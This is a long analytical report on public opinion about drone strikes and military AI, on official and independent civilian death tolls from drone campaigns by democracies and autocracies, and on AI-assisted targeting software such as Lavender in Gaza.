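In *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), Paul Lushenko tested whether outside approval makes a strike seem more legitimate. He had 555 Americans read about a fictional country that killed a terrorist and one civilian in a drone strike. Some read that the country used drones as a battlefield tactic, and others that drones were central to its national strategy. Some read that its allies approved its strikes, and others that it consulted nobody. A control group was told nothing about either.

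Respondents gave the strikes an average legitimacy rating of 6.2 out of 10. Tactical strikes that allies had approved scored nearly one point higher than strikes without such approval. Respondents who rated these approved strikes also held the country no more responsible for the civilian's death than the control group did. Lushenko recruited respondents through an online marketplace, and they were younger, better educated and more often white than Americans overall. Still, the result suggests that allied approval can make a strike seem more legitimate without making it safer for civilians.

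Lushenko, Kreps and Shyam Raman then surveyed 1,800 people in France and the United States. Hanchett (2022), in *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare*, reports that approval from a body such as the UN raised support in both countries. French respondents thought less of any unilateral strike, including one by France, while Americans were more lenient towards unilateral strikes by their own country.

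Brookings' *What makes a drone strike “legitimate” in the eyes of the public?* describes a related experiment that also varied whether a civilian died. Outside approval mattered to Americans only when a civilian died, while French respondents preferred tactical strikes with outside approval in both cases. Public opinion therefore gives leaders in these two long-standing democracies different incentives. A leader who reads American opinion correctly would seek allies' approval mainly to limit public disapproval if a strike kills a civilian.

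*Chaplains and the Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* reports an experiment in which US Army chaplains could regard drone strikes as legitimate and yet support them less.

### Two million Iranians for 20,000 Americans

The best-known experiment on how voters weigh foreign civilians against their own soldiers concerns nuclear weapons. Sagan and Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans to consider a modern version of President Truman's choice in 1945. According to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017), a representative sample in July 2015 read a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, 20,000 of whom might die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock Iran into surrender.

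The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that about 60 per cent of respondents approved of a strike that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians. Approval was almost the same, at just over 59 per cent, when the strike would kill 100,000. The larger strike would kill 100 civilians for each soldier saved, so anyone who approved of it to save soldiers valued a civilian's life at no more than a hundredth of a soldier's.

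These figures measure approval of a decision the president had already made. Fewer than half of respondents preferred the strike that killed 2 million. The gap between approval and preference suggests that some voters will accept a choice they would not have made themselves, which gives a president more freedom than a poll on preferences would show. Saving soldiers was also not the only motive. According to War on the Rocks, more than 40 per cent would kill 100,000 Iranians rather than let Ayatollah Khamenei remain spiritual leader. Sagan and Valentino found that belief in retribution strongly predicted support for the bomb.

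Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key question from the study with variations and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and expected a majority to oppose such an attack in a real war. More than 80 per cent of their respondents said civilians should never be the object of attack, according to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*. Both results can be true of the same people, because it is easier to endorse a rule when the question doesn't mention what following it would sacrifice.

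Dill, Sagan and Valentino's *Kettles of Hawks* compared four democracies and found that Israelis were the most hawkish, Americans and the French were about equally so, and the British were consistently the least willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians. In all four, support fell as the number of collateral civilian deaths rose, which is more encouraging than the Iran study, where support stayed flat at 59 per cent.

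A drone strike puts no pilot in danger, so it usually does not force voters to choose between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians. Concern for civilians may therefore affect opinion about drones more than it did in the Iran scenario, and the European results are consistent with this. But a government can reintroduce that choice by saying that the only alternative to the drone is a ground raid.

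### Nine countries on military AI

Most of these studies include no autocracy, so they cannot show whether voters in democracies object to careless force more than other people do. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) comes closer because one of its nine countries, China, is an autocracy. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each country for the study between late January and early March 2026. The sample did not include Russia, Israel, India, Turkey or Ukraine.

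Jungherr and colleagues ran a survey, not a randomised experiment. All respondents rated the same six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). In the three non-lethal uses, the AI analysed satellite images to find supply routes, recommended evacuation routes, or controlled drones that jammed enemy communications. In the three lethal uses, it identified possible targets for air strikes, suggested attacks during combat, or ran a defence system that destroyed enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also answered questions about their attitudes to AI, war and foreign powers.

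| Country | Average of six uses | AI identifies air-strike targets | AI destroys enemy units on its own | Belief that AI benefits society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.24 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.00 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 4.69 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 4.45 |
| France | 4.97 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 4.25 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 4.55 |
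| Germany | 4.83 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 4.25 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 4.11 |
| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 4.37 |

In every country, respondents rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones and gave the lowest rating to the system that killed without human intervention. Even so, only the British average for that system fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

China's public was the most permissive overall, but regime type explains little of the pattern. China's average is 0.09 points above Taiwan's, while Taiwan's is 0.69 above Britain's, so democracies differ far more from one another than China does from the nearest democracy. Taiwan also rated the autonomous system higher than China did. Regime type explains little of the variation in opinion about human control either. When AI moves from identifying targets to destroying units on its own, the rating drops by 0.78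 points in Britain and 0.43 in China, but by less than 0.43 in Italy, Spain and Taiwan.

Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support, and the rest was between people in the same country. The best predictor was a belief that AI benefits society. Respondents who scored one point higher on that belief rated military AI 0.45 points higher, compared with 0.17 points for each step towards hawkish views on war. Chinese respondents scored 0.87 points higher than British respondents on the benefits of AI. If the relationship within countries also holds between them, this difference would account for 0.39 of the 0.78-point gap between the two publics' ratings of military AI.

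The country averages are only approximately comparable, because tests showed that the six-item scale doesn't work identically in every country. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents felt unable to judge any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. Opponents of lethal autonomy were more likely than others to feel this way, so the averages probably overstate support, most of all in France. Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to criticise their armed forces, even in an online survey. They rated their trust in China to behave responsibly at 6.17 out of 7, while Americans gave the United States 4.64, but the survey can't distinguish sincere trust from caution.

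Respondents almost everywhere agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Americans averaged 6.05 out of 7 on that statement but gave 4.31 to a system that makes such decisions. The Iran studies conflict in a similar way, although the system's defensive purpose may have made it easier to accept. Principled opposition lowered support for that system but had almost no relationship with support for the six uses taken together.

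The public therefore objects least to the software that armed forces use most. A government that buys a system that recommends targets and keeps an officer in the approval chain will probably meet little resistance from voters, even if the officer has only seconds to check each target.

### How firm is the opposition to killer robots?

Horowitz tested American opinion on autonomous weapons in a 2016 article in *Research & Politics*. He found that opposition weakened when respondents read that the weapons would protect American soldiers better than the alternatives, or that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Consistent with this, people in the later nine-country survey who worried more about the risks of AI were slightly more willing to see armies use it. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may fear falling behind an adversary, though they can't distinguish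 this from other explanations with their data.

In experiments on Americans that began to appear in 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that attitudes toward autonomous weapons depend heavily on whether people think the weapons make more mistakes than human-operated ones. In 2026, Horowitz and Sarah Maxey distinguished people who object on principle to machines killing from people who object because they expect bad results.

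Suppose a human-operated drone hits the wrong target in 5 of every 100 strikes and an autonomous one does so in 2. Voters who care only about results should switch to the autonomous drone, even if voters who object on principle should not. If 60 per cent of voters oppose the weapon and two-thirds of them care only about results, a convincing test report could cut opposition to 20 per cent. Voters would rarely be able to check the report, because the government or the manufacturer would have run the test. Governments also supply most of the other facts that soften opposition, such as a rival's progress or the number of soldiers a weapon will save. An elected government that wants autonomous weapons therefore has a good chance of persuading its voters to accept them, which makes public opposition a weak safeguard.

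### When the aircraft shot down has no crew

Voters do not make decisions during a crisis, so political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg studied people closer to those who do. He ran what he calls comparative wargames, in which several teams of national-security professionals play through the same crisis with only one detail changed. The enemy shot down a crewed aircraft in some games and a drone in others. Teams that lost a drone responded with less force, and a survey experiment supported this result.

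When a drone is shot down, leaders face less pressure to retaliate because there is no pilot to avenge or rescue. The wargames are stronger evidence of this effect than President Trump's cancelled strike on Iran in 2019, because the teams faced the same situation except for the type of aircraft.

Restraint after each loss does not guarantee fewer clashes, because drones can change how often losses happen. In the invented example below, a government flies more patrols once they are uncrewed, and its rival is more willing to shoot.

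| | Crewed patrols | Drone patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per year | 100 | 300 |
| Aircraft shot down | 1 | 12 |
| Chance of an armed response to each loss | 60% | 10% |
| Expected armed responses per year | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Each crisis is calmer, but there are twice as many armed responses. A wargame that begins after the aircraft is lost cannot measure the two middle steps, which are the extra flights and the rival's readiness to fire.

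Lin-Greenberg did not aim to compare regimes. If elected leaders are more sensitive than autocrats to the deaths of their own soldiers, losing a drone instead of a pilot should reduce a democracy's willingness to escalate more than an autocracy's. Testing this would require officers from both kinds of state to play the same game, and players from an autocracy might give the answers they think their superiors want.

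### From an answer in a survey to a change in policy

Participants in all these studies receive facts that real voters often lack, partly because governments keep many strikes secret. Ceccoli and Bing (2015), in *Explaining Divergent Attitudes Toward Lethal Drone Strikes*, suggest that solid support for strikes may hide a poor understanding of them. In Kreps's experiment, support was about 24 points lower among people who read about the risk to non-combatants. If only one voter in ten learned of it, national support would fall from 52 per cent to just under 50, a change that many polls would miss.

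*What I don’t know can hurt you* reports experiments in which people found it more acceptable to kill a bystander along with a terrorist when they did not know who the bystander was. A news report that gives only the number of dead also leaves the victims anonymous.

Concern for civilians is also easy to express, as Johns and Davies point out about polls in which people say that foreign deaths trouble them. A respondent gives up nothing by lowering a rating half a point, but a voter who wants to punish a government for a drone strike may have to support a party with worse policies on taxes or health care. None of these experiments measured whether anyone would do that.

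Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion is unlikely to restrain a president who is considering nuclear weapons in wartime. Kreps and Wallace are more hopeful about drones. They argue that opinion affects how long a government can sustain a military policy, even if it does not stop the government from starting one, citing the American interventions in Vietnam, Lebanon, Somalia and Iraq. But American soldiers died in all four, while a drone campaign can continue for years without such losses.

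In 2013 President Barack Obama tightened the rules, requiring near certainty that a strike would kill no civilians. Lushenko links this decision to growing international criticism of the harm done in Pakistan. Polls at the time still showed strong American support for drone strikes, so fear of losing votes is unlikely to be the main reason. If foreign criticism influenced the decision more than voters did, the same pressure might restrain an autocracy that valued its foreign partners' approval.

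## Civilian deaths in the drone campaigns of democracies and autocracies

Foreign critics of the American strikes in Pakistan relied on estimates of civilian deaths, some of which were several times higher than others. Any comparison of democracies with autocracies has the same problem, because few governments publish a toll and outsiders have to estimate it from news reports, photographs and interviews.

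A fair comparison also requires similar weapons and wars. Most governments that fly large armed drones, such as the American Reaper, the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and the Chinese Wing Loong, have used them against militants or rebels. The use of small, cheap drones by Russian and Ukrainian soldiers against each other's trenches differs in both respects.

### Who counts the dead in American strikes

In November 2002 an American drone destroyed a car in Yemen, killing an al-Qaeda leader and five other men. The CIA began its campaign in Pakistan in 2004, and American attacks in Somalia began in 2007. New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) lists 48 strikes in Pakistan under President George W. Bush, 353 under Barack Obama and 13 under Donald Trump, with none documented since mid-2018.

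The U.S. government first published an overall death toll in July 2016. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American spy agencies, reported in its *Summary of U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) that 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The figures exclude Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, so they cover mainly Pakistan and Yemen, with a few strikes in Somalia and Libya.

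The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a group of reporters in London, recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths for the same years, about six times the government's count. Serle (2016) pointed out in the Bureau's reply that the two counts of total deaths were close, with a minimum of 2,436 for the government and 2,753 for the Bureau. The counts differed in how many of the dead were classed as civilians. Going by the minimums, civilians made up 2.6 per cent of the dead in the official count and 14 per cent in the Bureau's.

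The count by New America, a research institute in Washington, fell between them. Its yearly figures, which appear in Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016), add up to 216 to 254 civilians killed in 486 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia over the same seven years. Drones carried out about 95 per cent of the strikes in its data.

These organisations used different evidence. American officials drew on secret intelligence as well as outside reports, and argued that they had information after a strike that outsiders lacked. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Drone wars* (2017) lists its sources as officials, news media, academics and, at times, its own researchers on the ground. In one investigation with The Sunday Times, the Bureau concluded from villagers' accounts that 12 strikes had killed 57 civilians. New America and the Long War Journal, a website that tracks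 militant groups, used press reports. The Journal's *US airstrikes in the Long War* warns that its figures are estimates because militants control the areas struck and little reporting comes out of them.

In *Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, Grut and Shah (2012) and their colleagues at Columbia Law School compared the three trackers' counts for every strike in Pakistan in 2011 and reviewed the news reports the trackers had cited. New America had counted 3 to 9 civilian deaths, the Long War Journal 30, and the Bureau 68 to 157. The Columbia team counted 72 to 155.

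Some of the gap came from how many news reports each tracker read, and some from the Bureau's use of field research and court papers. New America and the Long War Journal also tended to keep early figures after later reports revised them. For a strike on 15 June 2011, the Long War Journal relied on an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn and counted five dead militants. Two days later Dawn identified four civilians among the dead, but the Long War Journal did not change its count.

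New America also counted a civilian death only if more than one outlet reported it. This seemingly cautious rule excludes civilians more readily than militants, because an anonymous official speaks to all the news agencies, while a dead man's brother may speak to only one newspaper. New America later revised its data, and by June 2016 its figure for 2011 was 53 to 67, although that total includes Yemen and Somalia.

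Grut and Shah also found that 52 of at least 72 civilians killed were identified by name, whereas anonymous officials were the only source for at least 100 of the 330 or more people reported as militants. The upper figure of 155 civilian deaths includes up to 73 that rested on weak evidence, such as the word of a single resident. For 2011 at least, the Bureau's lower figure is easier to defend than either its upper figure or the very low counts.

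Pakistan's government gave several different counts of civilian deaths from US drone strikes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a UN investigator reported in March 2013 that Pakistani officials had confirmed at least 400 civilian deaths and thought another 200 of the dead were probably non-combatants. A leaked official list covering most strikes from 2006 to October 2009 included at least 147 civilians among 746 dead. Later in 2013 the defence ministry announced that strikes since 2008 had killed only 67 civilians. The government privately tolerated some strikes while publicly condemning all of them, so it had reasons both to overstate and to understate the number.

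A government that honestly tries to count the civilians it kills might still count too few. Civilian casualties from air strikes are hard to recognise when they occur, according to *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, a report by the American military research centre CNA. In January 2015 the CIA bombed a house in Pakistan without knowing that al-Qaeda was holding two Western hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, inside. The United States learned who they were because two governments were looking for them. A Pakistani labourer killed in the same house would probably have been recorded as a militant.

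The problem is worse when the crew doesn't know who it is trying to kill. A *signature strike* targets someone whose behaviour looks like a militant's but whose name is unknown. Leaked CIA records described some of the dead only as "other militants" or "foreign fighters". The Bureau spent three years trying to name the people killed in Pakistan since 2004, and found the names of 732 of the at least 2,489 dead.

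### How much the American toll has varied

By New America's lower figures, 57 American strikes killed 98 civilians in 2009, or 1.7 per strike, and 39 strikes killed 2 in 2015, or 0.05 per strike. That rate fell by a factor of more than 30 in six years, under one president and with no change in the form of government. The Bureau also recorded a steep fall, with only three reported civilian deaths in Pakistan from the end of 2012 to mid-2016, two of them the hostages.

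Obama's "near certainty" rule of 2013 cannot explain most of this decline, because the rate had already dropped to 0.18 in 2010, before rising to 0.60 in 2011 and falling back to 0.19 in 2012. Smaller missiles, better intelligence and a shift from houses to vehicles are plausible causes, and a single strike on a crowded meeting can largely determine a year's rate. The trend continued in 2016. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) records 53 strikes, and Serle (2017) reports that the Bureau counted four to six civilians among 362 to 507 dead.

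In Somalia, by contrast, the estimate of civilian deaths from American action rose. The Bureau had put it at 10 to 58. Airwars, a British monitoring group that took over the Bureau's data, raised it to between 71 and 139 since 2007, adding ground raids and using documents released under freedom of information law. Airwars also records and grades local allegations, so it can report both the 284 deaths that Somalis alleged and the smaller number it thinks likely. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars found 61 events in which American action had allegedly harmed civilians, 31 of which the American command had confirmed or Airwars had rated "fair". Common Dreams cites a later Airwars range of 92 to 167 dead.

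Much of the increase came after 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises a comparison by Airwars and The Intercept of the two years before and after December 2017, when the American military began using Project Maven's image-recognition software in Somalia. Alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79.

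Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from an increase in the number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes, and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike. No one can attribute those 19 to the software, because earlier in 2017 Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed the near-certainty requirement there. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, claims only that there is no evidence the software reduced harm.

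US strikes in Somalia have multiplied again since January 2025. *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (Army Times, 2026) gives the official count as 10 strikes in 2024 and 124 in 2025, and *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) counts at least 104 more by 1 December 2026. The highest yearly total before 2025 was 63. Long War Journal (2026) warns that even the number of strikes may be too low, because US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, no longer gives complete information.

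The official record contains almost no information on civilian deaths. U.S. Africa Command (AFRICOM) assessed that it killed 120 people in Somalia in 2023, none of them civilians, according to New America's *How Many People Does the U.S. Assess it Killed in Somalia*. By April 2025 it had assessed that another 14 strikes killed about 76 people, again none of them civilians, according to New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* (2025). It stopped releasing casualty figures in May 2025.

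On 15 November 2025 American aircraft struck Jamaame, a town in southern Somalia. The Guardian (2026) used photographs, video, witness accounts and X-rays of shrapnel wounds to establish that at least 12 civilians died, eight of them children. Witnesses counted at least 15 explosions, two of them at a Qur'an school. The US military said it had attacked the militant group al-Shabaab, but every witness The Guardian interviewed said the group was not in the town. Somali ground troops took part in the operation, so there is some doubt about who caused which damage, but witnesses consistently said that missiles from the air killed these people. The United States has not acknowledged any of the deaths.

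Strikes in Yemen have also become harder to track. Sterman (2026), in *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?*, examines reports of renewed American drone strikes on al-Qaeda there, which officials deny. If the reports are right, no official figure includes the people killed in these strikes.

### Britain's one civilian and France's wedding

The Royal Air Force bombed Islamic State in Iraq and Syria from 2014, using Reaper drones and crewed jets. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, the Ministry of Defence reported that its strikes up to 2019 had killed or injured 4,315 fighters and killed one civilian. The civilian was a man on a motorbike who rode into the path of a Reaper's missile in Syria in March 2018.

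The British ministry's count of civilian deaths is very hard to believe. American officials, who had reason to keep their own number low, acknowledged killing one non-combatant for every 37 combatants outside the war zones. At that rate, British strikes would have killed more than 100 civilians, and many of those strikes hit city buildings where families were hiding. The most likely explanation is the one CNA gives for American counts. The ministry looked for civilian deaths mainly from the air, and bodies inside a collapsed house are hard to see from above. There is no agreed independent toll for British strikes alone, because the coalition did not usually say whose aircraft had carried out an attack.

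In France's disputed case, two Mirage fighter jets bombed a gathering of men near the village of Bounti in central Mali on 3 January 2021, after a Reaper drone had watched the site for more than an hour. Investigators from the UN peacekeeping mission in Mali interviewed several hundred people in person and by telephone. They concluded in March that about 100 civilians had gathered to celebrate a wedding, that five armed men were among them, and that the bombs killed at least 22 people, 19 of them civilians.

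The French defence ministry rejected this account, saying that there had been no wedding, that its intelligence had identified an armed group over several days, and that the dead were about 30 fighters. It also criticised the UN investigators for relying on witnesses whose names they withheld. Those witnesses lived among armed groups that kill informers, so anonymity was hard to avoid, but outsiders cannot check their accounts. France never released the Reaper's video, which could have shown whether weapons were present and women and children absent, as it claimed. The published evidence better supports the UN's account.

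### Governments that bought their drones

Turkish and Chinese sales have brought large armed drones to armies across Africa since 2015, according to Inkstick's *Drones Are Ramping Up Death Tolls in African Conflicts*. *Death on Delivery* (2025), a report by Drone Wars UK, a British group that campaigns against armed drones, counted more than 943 civilians killed in at least 50 incidents across Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Somalia and Sudan between November 2021 and November 2024. It also verified that five of the six countries operate the Bayraktar TB2.

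Ethiopia had some of the deadliest incidents. During its war against the authorities of its northern Tigray region, a drone struck a camp for displaced people at Dedebit on 7 January 2022. The UN human rights office established that at least 59 people died. UN-appointed experts later found the federal government responsible, but it rejected their report. Drone Wars UK reports that a strike on the village of Ch'obi in October 2022 killed more than 85 civilians.

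Human Rights Watch investigated three strikes in Burkina Faso from August to November 2023, which hit two crowded markets and a funeral and killed at least 60 civilians. The military government had announced each as a success against Islamist fighters. Accounts of the Malian army's strikes conflict in the same way. One entry in Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery sources* lists a government news report of a hit on a "terrorist pick-up" alongside local posts about civilian casualties. Another records at least 12 civilians killed at Kidal on 7 November 2023, in strikes that hit, among other places, a base that UN peacekeepers had left days earlier. The UN mission that had investigated the strike on the wedding at Bounti was by then leaving Mali at the military government's demand, and no other body with its mandate and access remained to investigate the Kidal strikes.

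In Nigeria's worst case, two army drone strikes on 3 December 2023 accidentally hit villagers celebrating the Prophet Muhammad's birthday at Tudun Biri, in Kaduna State. The national emergency agency counted 85 dead, and other reports put the toll as high as 125. The army admitted the strikes and said it had mistaken the crowd for bandits. Denial would have been difficult, because the village was in government territory and hundreds of people had seen the attack.

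Both sides in Sudan's civil war use armed drones. In January 2025 a strike on the main working hospital in El Fasher killed about 70 people, according to the World Health Organization, and local officials blamed the rebel Rapid Support Forces. In June a strike on a hospital in Al Mujlad killed more than 40, and Sudanese lawyers blamed the army. Each side denies such attacks. The Rapid Support Forces are not a government, so they can't be classified by regime type.

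Turkey has used drones for years against Kurdish militants in Iraq and Syria, and says it strikes only fighters. Chatham House notes that an attack in northern Iraq in August 2020 killed two Iraqi officers, leading to accusations that Turkey had violated Iraq's sovereignty. In August 2022 a drone killed four girls at a UN-supported education centre near Hasakah in north-eastern Syria, and Kurdish officials blamed Turkey. Known death tolls from single Turkish strikes are mostly much lower than those in Ethiopia or Nigeria. Turkey builds its own drones, has flown them in combat longer than its customers have, and often targets one person in a car.

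The Emirates supported the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar in his attack on Tripoli. In November 2019 an Emirati drone hit a biscuit factory there and killed eight civilians, according to Human Rights Watch, which found no sign of a military presence. In Yemen in April 2018, the Emirates reportedly used a Chinese-made drone to kill a more conventional target, a Houthi leader named Saleh al-Samad. Bombs from crewed jets killed most of the civilians who died in air strikes by the Saudi-led coalition, which included the Emirates.

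### Three fleets over Somalia

Somalia offers a nearly controlled comparison because several governments fly armed drones there against the same two enemies, al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State.

The United States announces its strikes in press releases and, until 2025, gave a death toll, while the Emirates do not announce theirs. WardheerNews' *US-backed UAE 'ghost strikes' killing civilians in Somalia* (2026) relays The Guardian's investigation of undeclared attacks in the northern region of Puntland, which Somali officials say the Emirates have carried out for two years. One killed two men who, their relatives said, were collecting frankincense. Weapons experts said the fragments beside the bodies were probably from a Chinese guided bomb that the Emirates are known to use. The Emirates declined to comment. In a third set of strikes, in March 2024, Turkish-made drones supporting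 a Somali army operation killed 23 civilians on a farm, according to Amnesty International.

The United States, a democracy, the United Arab Emirates, a closed autocracy, and a Somali force equipped by Turkey have all killed civilians in Somalia within three years. The clearest difference between the first two is that the United States publicly acknowledges most of its strikes. However, the Emirati drones fly from an airport in Bosaso that also houses an American intelligence centre, and US Africa Command says that it coordinates with other countries but won't disclose how. If the United States supplies intelligence for Emirati strikes, it is partly responsible for the undeclared ones, and a table that assigns each death to one country would not show this.

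Official and independent tolls diverge under almost every kind of government:

| State | V-Dem class at the time | Campaign or incident | Civilians killed, official | Civilians killed, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Liberal democracy | Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya, 2009–2015 | 64–116 | 380–801 (Bureau) |
| United States | Electoral democracy | Jamaame, Somalia, 2025 | None acknowledged | At least 12 (The Guardian) |
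| United Kingdom | Liberal democracy | Iraq and Syria, 2014–2019, drones and jets | 1 | No agreed British toll |
| France | Liberal democracy | Bounti, Mali, 2021, jets | None acknowledged | 19 (UN mission) |
| Nigeria | Near the line between democracy and autocracy | Tudun Biri, 2023 | 85 | 85–125 (Drone Wars UK) |
| Turkey | Electoral autocracy | Near Hasakah, Syria, 2022 | None acknowledged | 4 (Kurdish officials) |
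| Ethiopia | Electoral autocracy | Dedebit, Tigray, 2022 | None acknowledged | At least 59 (UN) |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | Tripoli, Libya, 2019 | None acknowledged | 8 (Human Rights Watch) |
| Mali | Closed autocracy | Kidal, 2023 | None acknowledged | At least 12 (Drone Wars UK) |
| Burkina Faso | Closed autocracy | Three strikes, 2023 | None acknowledged | At least 60 (Human Rights Watch) |
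| Sudan (army) | Closed autocracy | Al Mujlad, 2025 | None acknowledged | More than 40 (WHO) |

Most of the single incidents in the lower half are deadlier than Jamaame or Bounti. But they were chosen because they were notorious, and some American strikes have been comparably deadly. In December 2009, an attack on a camp in Yemen killed 41 civilians, about half of them children. Counts of drone strikes omit it because the missiles came from the sea.

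### Deaths per strike

Dividing the Bureau's range of 380 to 801 civilian deaths by the government's 473 strikes gives 0.8 to 1.7 deaths per strike for the American campaign. For the African campaigns, Drone Wars UK's 943 civilian deaths over 50 incidents gives 18.9 per incident. By this measure, the African strikes were 11 to 24 times as deadly for civilians.

The comparison is invalid because the American figure counts every strike, including those that harmed no civilians, while Drone Wars UK counted only incidents in which civilians died. A fairer comparison uses only incidents that harmed civilians for both sides. In Somalia up to 2020, Somalis alleged 284 deaths in 61 such incidents, or 4.7 per incident. This narrows the gap to about fourfold, though it would be wider with the lower death tolls that Airwars thinks likely.

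The fourfold gap may still be an overestimate, because an organisation that collects incidents from news reports will find the massacres but miss many of the strikes that killed only one or two people. If Drone Wars UK had missed 100 strikes that killed two civilians each, the African average would be 7.6 and the gap would be less than twofold, though the total death toll would rise to 1,143.

Either record could have more deaths per strike. The 943 deaths would match the Bureau's lower American rate if they came from about 1,170 strikes, and its upper rate if they came from about 560. Six wars in three years could well have produced that many strikes, but the armies involved don't publish complete totals, so nobody outside them can tell which rate is higher.

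Even with that number, the rates would cover different kinds of missions. In Pakistan the CIA usually hunted particular men or small groups, could wait days for a clear shot and had no troops nearby who needed help. Ethiopia's and Sudan's armies were fighting for towns against forces that could have defeated them. The task also matters within the American record. Common Dreams' *Obama's Secret Wars* (2016) notes that, on official figures, the secret strikes killed about one non-combatant for every seven strikes, while UN data for Afghanistan in 2014 show one civilian killed for every 11 international airstrikes. The first ratio uses the government's lowest estimate of deaths, and its highest gives one for every four strikes.

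Targeting individuals is not necessarily safer for civilians. Research cited in a Chatham House paper found that repeated attempts to kill 24 men in Pakistan killed 874 other people, some of whom were presumably militants. The Chatham House paper also reports that, according to classified data on Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, drone strikes were ten times as likely as conventional air attacks to cause civilian casualties.

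The location of a strike affects both who is killed and whether the deaths are discovered. A missile that hits a car on a mountain road kills the people inside, while one that hits a market kills shoppers. Pakistan's tribal areas were nearly closed to journalists, but a few reporters got in and three organisations tracked the strikes there for more than a decade. Tigray was under a communications blackout for much of its war, and a market in rebel-held Burkina Faso may be days from the nearest independent reporter. Reporting bias therefore probably hides a larger share of the deaths in the African campaigns than of those from American strikes, which makes the higher recorded tolls in Africa stronger evidence of a real difference.

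That is reasonable evidence that drone strikes by African governments since 2021 have killed more civilians per harmful incident than American strikes in Somalia did. It is much weaker evidence that autocracy is the reason, because those governments had also bought their drones recently, had fewer analysts and were fighting at home. Nigeria, which holds competitive elections, had one of the worst incidents, while Turkey, an electoral autocracy with an experienced drone force, has few known strikes on that scale. Training and intelligence would explain both cases better than regime type does. The fourfold gap between groups of countries is also small compared with the more than thirtyfold change in the American rate between 2009 and 2015.

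The best future test may be in Pakistan, where the army now flies armed drones over some of the same districts that the CIA once struck. The terrain, the villages and some of the militant groups are the same, but the strikes are now carried out by a government that V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy. If someone recorded each Pakistani strike, including those that killed no civilians, as the Bureau did for the American ones, comparing the two campaigns would avoid most of the objections above. The main difficulty would be access, since the army that launches the strikes also controls the roads into those districts.

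## AI-assisted targeting and autonomous drones in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

The American drone campaigns in Pakistan and Somalia never averaged one strike a day in any year, so analysts had time to study each target. In Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026, Israel and the United States hit hundreds of targets a day using software that proposes and ranks them. Russia and Ukraine have tested a different technology, drones that choose their targets after launch.

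### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who writes for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. He described the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, in November 2023, and Lavender, which recommends people to attack, in April 2024. His account of Lavender drew on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The Guardian, which had their accounts in advance, published its own report the same day.

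According to the officers, the army trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software looked for similar traits among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Commanders set the minimum score that put a man on the list, which at one point held about 37,000 names. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) gives the same figure.

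Early in the war, officers checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then approved wide use of the list. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had only a loose connection to the armed groups or none. One officer said that from then on he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. A second program alerted the army when a listed man entered his family home, where it was easiest to bomb him.

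The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and that on several occasions the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one commander.

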